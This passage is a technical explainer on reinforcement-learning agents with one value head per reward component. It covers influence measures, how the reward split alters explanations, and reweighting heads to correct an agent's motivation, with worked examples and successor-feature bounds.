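The measure was most useful early in training, when the falling penalty had far more influence than forward progress and the forward head predicted almost no reward. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was keeping the agent from trying to walk. When they started training with a much smaller weight on falling, the agents made more forward progress early on. This supports their interpretation of the heads better than a plausible story about a single run would, because the interpretation led to a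 prediction that could have failed.

In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged fractional influence over ten training runs. At the start of training, the landing reward had little influence and the crash penalty had a lot, though the penalty's influence later declined. Position, angle and velocity remained influential throughout, which agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues saw near the pad. Several other components never had much influence, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that these might be unnecessary or need more attention.

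Deleting a component on that basis would be risky. An average can hide a component that matters only in rare states, such as the falling penalty, which mattered at the edge of the pit. The crash penalty could also lose influence because the agent now avoids states where a small change in throttle affects the risk of a crash.

Both shortcuts limit the formula to one step of policy change. In the throttle example, safety and fuel have equal influence, but removing safety moves the best throttle by 0.6 and removing fuel moves it by 0.4. Even those distances depend on the current safety head, whose values would change if the designer retrained the agent without the fuel component.

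### How the split changes the reading

The designer chooses how to divide the total reward, and many divisions produce the same behaviour. Take any quantity $F$ that depends on what happens in a step, add it to component A's reward and subtract it from component B's. With equal weights, the total reward is the same as before, and so are the composite value and the best policy. The component values change by the expected discounted sum of $F$ under the joint policy, written $Q_F$:

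$$Q_A' = Q_A + Q_F, \qquad Q_B' = Q_B - Q_F$$

In the lander example, suppose the designer decides that a crash is partly a failed landing and counts 40 of the 100 penalty points under "landing". The other components keep their values.

| Component | Careful | Quick | Difference | Difference before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | +97.2 | +86 | +11.2 | +8 |
| Crash | −1.2 | −6 | +4.8 | +8 |

The agent flies exactly as before, and the total still favours the careful descent by 7.5 points. But the landing entry alone, at 11.2, now exceeds the 9.5 points against the careful descent, so MSX⁺ drops the crash component and contains only landing. Each explanation is correct for its own split, so a designer can't conclude from the second that the risk of crashing no longer matters.

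Some changes to the split affect the heads' outputs but not the explanation. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score for a state, with a score of zero once the episode has ended, and move the term

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

from one component to another. As in the performance difference lemma, the discounted terms cancel over an episode, and only $-\Phi(s)$ for the starting state remains. This is the same for every action, so both heads' outputs shift while every entry in the RDX stays the same. Differences between actions are therefore somewhat more robust than the outputs themselves, though the crash example shows that they also depend on the split.

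The problem is greatest when one event contributes to several components. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* splits its reward into delay, data rate and the share of packets that arrive, and identifies packet delivery as the main contributor to good performance. The paper also notes that lost packets can cause delay, because some protocols resend them. A designer could count that harm under either delivery or delay, and the choice would change how important each component appears.

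### When a separate network chooses the actions

In an actor-critic agent, the actor selects an action without using the value heads' outputs, so differences between those outputs can describe the action's likely consequences without explaining why the actor selected it.

How closely the heads match the actor's choices depends on how the actor learned. In SAC-D, the heads have at least shaped those choices through training, but the actor may lag behind the critic or settle on an action that the critic rates below another. If it still picks the quick descent in the first lander example, that choice gains 9 points for main-engine fuel and 0.5 for the side engines but loses 17 for landing, crash and angle. The positive entries total less than the negative ones, so there is no MSX⁺. The heads' estimates make this the wrong choice and don't show why the agent made it.

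MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the link is even weaker in methods that train the actor on the returns it received. Many critics in these methods predict only the value of a state, $V_i(s)$, which the algorithm subtracts from the observed return to reduce noise. The output of such a head doesn't depend on the action, so it provides neither an RDX nor an influence score. A researcher could still estimate each component's return for a particular action by simulating what follows, but this wouldn't show what in the actor's network produced the action.

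Byrnes's proposal has a similar gap. The part of his agent that suggests thoughts and actions trains on the total alone, and the agent uses the component values only when it compares options. He acknowledges that an agent may sometimes act out of habit without comparing options, and the component values would then play no part in the choice.

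## What happens when the weight on one head is changed?

Byrnes also wanted separate heads for control. If the people running an advanced agent decide that part of its reward was a mistake, they can correct the reward, but an agent that learns by bootstrapping carries the correction back through its predictions one step at a time. In the meantime, it keeps pursuing things that were worthwhile only because of the old reward. Byrnes wanted an agent's motivation to respond as quickly as a car responds to its steering wheel. With one head per component, a designer could set the weight on the unwanted head to zero, and every total in the network would change immediately.

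In *reweighting*, the designer changes the weights on the heads after training without changing the network. Its weakness is policy dependence, because joint-policy heads predict what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it did under the old weights.

### One step of policy improvement

Assume for now that the agent chooses actions directly from the weighted sum of its heads. Let $\pi$ be the joint policy for the old weights $w$, and let every head be exact. As MacGlashan and colleagues note, the weights multiply the heads from outside, so a designer can change them without changing what any head should predict. With new weights $w'$, the sum

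$$Q_{w'}^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w'_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

is the exact value, under the new weights, of taking action $a$ and then following the old policy. The reweighted agent takes the action with the highest sum in every state. Call its policy $\pi'$.

The performance difference lemma shows that this can't make things worse. In every state, $\pi'$ takes the action that looks best under the new weights, so the advantage of that action over the old policy is zero or positive. The change in value is a discounted sum of these advantages, and therefore

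$$Q_{w'}^{\pi'}(s,a) \ge Q_{w'}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Textbooks call this step *policy improvement*. It guarantees that the reweighted agent does at least as well under the new weights as the old policy would have, but the agent still may not behave optimally, because it evaluates each choice as if the old policy would take over afterwards.

If a single action commits the lander to either the careful or the quick descent, the old heads already contain the correct values for both. The agent therefore switches to the quick descent without retraining when the designer triples the fuel weight.

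### Why the stop/go agent keeps stopping

The stop/go task with a penalty of *p* = 9 shows the opposite case. Under the original weights, the agent stops at the start for 4 points and would leave if it reached the second state. If the designer sets B's weight to zero, the penalty for "take" no longer matters, and the best behaviour is to go and then take, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Stage | Choice in the second state | Head A, "go" | Choice at the start | Earned from A |
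|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | leave | 1.8 | stop | 4 |
| B's weight set to zero, old heads | take | 1.8 | stop | 4 |
| B's weight set to zero, heads re-evaluated | take | 9 | go | 9 |

Reweighting changes the agent's choice in the second state, but head A's value for "go" is still based on the old policy, in which the agent leaves. The agent therefore stops before it can use its new choice. Retraining the heads for the changed policy raises head A's value for "go" to 9, and a second improvement step then finds the best behaviour.

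One can split the full change in an action's value into two parts. With $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the new weights,

$$Q_{w'}^{\pi^*} - Q_{w}^{\pi} = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\, Q_i^{\pi} + \sum_i w'_i \big(Q_i^{\pi^*} - Q_i^{\pi}\big)$$

Reweighting gives only the first sum. For "go", that sum is zero. The old agent would have avoided the penalty, so head B's output was already zero and removing its weight changes nothing. The whole change of 7.2 comes from the second sum, which the agent can get only by learning how its own behaviour has changed.

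Longer tasks need more rounds of re-evaluation. Suppose the agent has to choose "go" three times in a row to reach the second state, and can instead stop at any of the three steps for 4 points. The first re-evaluation corrects only the last choice, because the values of the earlier ones are still based on the agent stopping at the next step. The agent keeps earning 4 until the third re-evaluation, and then earns 7.29.

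### How much can one step lose?

Research on *transfer*, in which an agent reuses on one task what it learned on another, has produced general bounds on this loss. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that differ only in the weights on a list of features of each step. A policy's *successor features* are the expected discounted sums of those features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, showed that the features can be rewards, in which case the successor features are ordinary action values. Exact joint-policy heads are therefore the successor features of one policy.

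The bounds also cover an agent that has learned several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, each with its own set of heads. In *generalised policy improvement*, the agent evaluates every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a \max_j\, \hat{Q}_{w'}^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

If each of these values is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$Q_{w'}^{\pi'}(s,a) \ge \max_j Q_{w'}^{\pi_j}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

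Reweighting a single agent is the case $n = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 points could lower the return by up to 20 points.

The $\varepsilon$ in this bound is the error of the sum under the new weights, which can be much larger than under the old ones. Suppose that, for the careful descent, the landing head is 5 points too high and the fuel head 5 points too low. At a fuel weight of 1, the errors cancel and the total is correct. As the designer raises the fuel weight, an agent with accurate heads switches to the quick descent at a weight of 1.78, but this agent switches at 1.5. Trunk interference can therefore spoil reweighting even if it has no effect on the agent's present behaviour. If the heads are trained only on their total, the division between them is arbitrary, and the reweighted sum may be meaningless.

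Barreto and colleagues' second bound compares the agent with the best policy for the new weights. It assumes that each old policy $\pi_j$ was optimal for its own weights $w_j$:

$$Q_{w'}^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q_{w'}^{\pi'}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w' - w_j \rVert + \varepsilon\Big)$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the largest vector of component rewards in a single step. The bound formalises the idea that an agent should do well if it has already solved a similar task, but it is very loose. In the stop/go example, the weights move by a distance of 1 and $\phi_{\max}$ is about 13.5, so the bound allows a loss of 269 points, while the actual loss is 5.

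When only one weight changes and the heads are exact, a little algebra gives something more useful. Let $k$ be the component whose weight changes. The old policy is at least as good as the reweighted one under the old weights, and the reweighted one is at least as good under the new weights. Adding these two inequalities cancels every component except $k$:

$$(w'_k - w_k)\big(V_k^{\pi'} - V_k^{\pi}\big) \ge 0$$

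If a designer lowers the weight on a component, the agent's return from that component can't go up. This is close to what Byrnes wanted, and it holds after a single step. But it doesn't cover the other components. For example, tripling the lander's fuel weight saves fuel but makes a crash five times as likely.

Similar algebra limits the loss compared with full retraining:

$$V_{w'}^{\pi^*} - V_{w'}^{\pi'} \le (w'_k - w_k)\big(V_k^{\pi^*} - V_k^{\pi}\big)$$

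For the stop/go agent, the right-hand side is −1 × (−8.1 − 0) = 8.1. In Lunar Lander, the crash return always lies between −100 and 0, so changing the crash weight by 0.01 can cause a loss of at most 1 point, whereas the general bound is at least 200. Both results require that the old policy was optimal for the old weights, which is only roughly true of a trained network.

Reweighting also can't give an agent an objective that none of its heads predicts. Barreto and colleagues' 2018 paper extends the second bound to such cases by adding a term for the largest single-step difference between the desired reward and the closest weighted sum of existing components.

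### Does editing the values change the motive at once?

Byrnes illustrates the delay with a person who watches football only because it helps him fit in with his friends. If social approval stopped feeling rewarding, he would keep watching until the value he had learned to place on football caught up with the change. Separate heads would avoid this delay because the value of watching football would be part of the approval head's output from the start. Setting that head's weight to zero would remove that value immediately, however indirect the link between football and approval.

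Reweighting doesn't update the forecast of the agent's later behaviour, so the agent can end up avoiding something it no longer has any reason to avoid. In the stop/go task with *p* = 4, the agent goes and takes. Suppose a component C is added that gives 1 point for going, and the designer then sets A's weight to zero. The agent could go, leave, and keep C's point without penalty. But head B still outputs −3.6 for "go" because the old agent would have taken, so the total for going is −2.6 and the agent stops.

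The heads also become a poor guide to what the reweighted agent will do. When the designer removes B's weight at *p* = 9, head B still outputs 0 for "go". But if something put the agent in the second state, it would now choose to take and incur the full penalty. Someone who disabled a safety penalty and kept monitoring its head would see a forecast of no harm, based on a policy the agent no longer follows. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that new weights don't show what to expect after retraining, and this example shows the same problem before any retraining.

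An agent that can simulate its environment depends less on old forecasts. If the stop/go agent simulates "go", it reaches the second state, where the reweighted total for "take" is 10, and can calculate that going is worth 9. In this task, each simulated step has the same effect as one re-evaluation, so the version with three choices needs three simulated steps. Bagot and colleagues note that some researchers see successor features as a middle ground between learning a model of the environment and learning only a sum of rewards. The behaviour here fits that view, since the heads adapt to new weights much faster than a single value would, but not as fully as a planner with an accurate model.

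Byrnes raised a different problem. Changing the heads' weights doesn't change the part of his agent that suggests thoughts and actions, so old habits would still come to mind. But as soon as the agent considered such an action, the edited values would make it unappealing. He thought this was probably enough, since an AI system is mainly dangerous when it comes up with clever new plans, and such planning would almost certainly use the value function.

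However, the edit can only make the agent reject suggestions, and can't make the unedited part suggest actions that the new weights favour. If that part suggests "go" 1 percent of the time because going used to be a bad idea, an agent that compares ten suggestions would consider "go" in only about 10 percent of cases, even if its heads were perfectly up to date.

The claim about planning also depends on the agent's design. In an ordinary actor-critic agent, changing the heads' weights doesn't affect behaviour until the actor trains again. Sophisticated planning also doesn't have to involve the critic. The puzzle-solving agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* appears to form plans inside the network that selects its actions. If an advanced agent planned this way, its plans would still reflect the old weights after the change.

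### Changing the weights during training

A designer who changes a weight during training avoids the one-step limit, because the agent keeps re-evaluating its heads and improving its policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the weight on the falling penalty for their two-legged walker early in training, starting it at 0.01 and raising it to nearly 1 over about a million training steps. The schedule improved forward progress over the first 200,000 steps, and the forward reward had more influence than the falling penalty from early on.

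Separate heads suit schedules that raise a penalty's weight during training. The head that predicts the falling penalty trains on the full penalty throughout, even while its weight is near zero, so stored experience stays valid and the head already has an estimate when the weight rises. With a single value output, each change of weight would change the reward, and the critic would have to learn a new total. Even with separate heads, this head's target moves as the policy changes, and the resulting errors can pass through the shared layers to the other heads.

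*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to schedule the weights. Before training, the model reads a description of the task and the code for each reward component, and writes a set of rules for calculating the weights. Every 100 training epochs, it receives the robot's performance on each component and picks one of these rules. Each head provides an advantage estimate $A_k$ for its component, and the actor trains on the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k A_k$.

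Huang and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks with legged robots, robotic hands and a drone. The full method raised the average return by about 6.5 percent compared with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic algorithm. But the language model also wrote an extra reward component for each task, and without it the average gain works out at about 4.3 percent. Some of that gain may come from splitting the critic rather than from changing the weights, since the main comparison doesn't include a split critic with constant weights. A fixed rule for changing the weights, taken from HDPG, did worse than PPO on two of the six tasks, including Ant, where it scored 8,852 against 9,503. This supports their argument that no single rule suits every robot.

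MacGlashan and colleagues' schedule ends by bringing the falling weight back to almost its original value, so the agent finishes training on nearly the reward its designer wrote. Huang and colleagues' algorithm has no step that restores the original weights, so the final policy may reflect a trade-off that nobody chose. Anyone interpreting that policy's heads would need to know how the weights changed during training as well as their final values.

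### Removing a component

For an agent that acts on the sum of its heads, deleting a head and its reward has the same immediate effect as setting the head's weight to zero. If the designer deletes B from the stop/go agent, head A still outputs 1.8 for "go". That number reflects a decision to leave that only made sense because of B's penalty, so B still influences head A after being deleted.

How long this lasts depends on the data. An agent that always stops never visits the second state, so it never learns that "go" is now worth 9. If it stores its values in a table with a learning rate of 0.1, it has to try "go" four times before the value rises above the 4 points for stopping. If it explores "go" in 5 percent of episodes, that takes about 80 episodes on average. A designer can avoid the wait if the agent has kept old experience from the second state that includes taking. The recorded rewards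 are still correct, so the designer can retrain the remaining heads for the new policy before the agent acts again.

A one-step test like the influence measure of MacGlashan and colleagues would also have missed B's importance. Removing B without changing head A leaves the first choice the same, but removing B and retraining reverses it.

In a network with a trunk, the deleted component's effects on the shared weights also remain. If training on fuel use had moved the crash head's output from −2 to −1.8, deleting the fuel head wouldn't move it back; only further training of the crash head could. If training on fuel use also helped maintain trunk features that the crash head relies on, the crash head may slowly get worse once that training stops. An actor that learned while the component was in force will likewise keep behaving as it did until new training changes it.

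### Learning several policies in advance

If a designer expects to change the weights, the agent can learn more than one policy in advance. Suppose the stop/go agent also learns the best policy for A alone, which is to go and take, and trains a second pair of heads for it. For "go", these heads output 9 for A and −8.1 for B. With generalised policy improvement, the agent now goes as soon as the designer sets B's weight to zero. It also makes the right choice for every other non-negative weight on B, going if the weight is below about 0.62 and stopping if it is higher.

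Own-greedy heads already contain part of this information, since A's own-greedy value for "go" is also 9. But for any nonzero weight on B, the agent also needs B's value under the policy that is best for A. Each policy therefore needs a head for every component, so nine policies for the nine-component lander would need 81 heads.

Barreto and colleagues tested such a library of policies in a small four-room world. The agent picked up three kinds of object on its way to a goal, and the reward for each kind changed at random every 20,000 steps, 250 times in total. An agent that stored successor features for its earlier policies earned more than twice the average return of one that reused its old policies without successor features.

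The 2018 paper tested the idea in a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw through a first-person camera. After training on a few basic tasks, the agent could act well on new combinations of rewards almost immediately. On some tasks, agents that learned the new task directly eventually matched or overtook it. On almost all tasks, the most successful version started from the combined old policies and then learned a new policy for the current weights.

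The policies in the library matter as much as the components. Barreto and colleagues imagine an agent whose training tasks contain only negative rewards. Any new task could be represented by changing the signs and weights on the agent's heads, but the best policy in every training task is to stand still. The agent would therefore have no useful behaviour to combine when a task offered positive rewards. The original stop/go agent has much the same problem, since its heads cover both components but its only policy is to stop.

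Another approach is to make the weights an input. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) defines a generalised policy, built from a set of learned policies, as a function of the state and the weight vector. Barreto and colleagues point out a similarity to *universal value function approximators*, single networks that take a description of the goal along with the state. A critic that takes the weights as input could have one head per component, $Q_i(s,a,w)$, each trained to predict its component's return under the best policy for the given weights. This would remove the limitation that MacGlashan and colleagues describe, because a designer could enter a new fuel weight and see how often the retrained lander would crash.

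The forecast would be reliable only for weights covered in training, and some of the values the network has to learn change abruptly with the weight. In the stop/go task, the correct output of head A for "go" drops from 9 to 1.8 when B's weight rises above 0.89, because the agent then switches from taking to leaving. A network trained on only a few weights could easily put the jump in the wrong place. The shared trunk also has to represent all these different values, which creates more opportunities for interference.

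A recent method for language models mixes policies without using value heads at all. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train one policy for each reward, plus a "negative" policy that learns what responses look like when they fail on any of the rewards. All of them use the same language model, with a different learned prefix for each policy. To produce the next token (a word or part of a word), the method adds up the policies' scores for every possible token:

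$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \beta z_{\text{neg}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \beta = 1$$

The user can change the weights $\alpha_k$ at any time without retraining.

Liang and colleagues varied the reward weights on a benchmark in which models have to call software functions, with rewards for correctness, format and length. In each of three settings, one reward had a weight of 0.55 and the other two had weights of 0.25. The share of correct answers was highest, at 31.5 percent, when correctness had the largest weight. The share in the right format was highest, at 98.1 percent, when format did, and the reasoning was longest when length did. The researchers didn't test more extreme changes, such as switching a reward off.

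The mathematics behind the method suggests that large changes would run into the same limit as reweighting. Let $\mu$ be the mixed policy that writes the training responses, and $\eta$ the size of an update. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the ideal policy for reward $k$ gives each complete response a probability proportional to its probability under $\mu$ times $e^{\eta R_k}$. For a single next token $x$, this implies

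$$\log \pi_k(x) = \log \mu(x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{\eta R_k} \mid x\big] + \text{const} \approx \log \mu(x) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R_k \mid x] + \text{const}$$

where the approximation holds for small $\eta$. The last expectation is the reward to expect if the *mixed* policy finishes the response, which makes it a joint-policy value. Changing the weights at this point is therefore again one improvement step from the mixture used in training. Using the mixture to write the training responses does seem to help: when each policy wrote its own responses instead, overall accuracy on the benchmark fell from 53.5 to 52.5 percent.

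The shared language model acts as the trunk. Liang and colleagues use a stop-gradient to prevent the negative policy's errors from updating it, but the policies for the individual rewards all update it, so they can still interfere with each other. Each additional reward also requires another pass through the full model for each token, whereas another head on a critic's trunk adds almost no computation.
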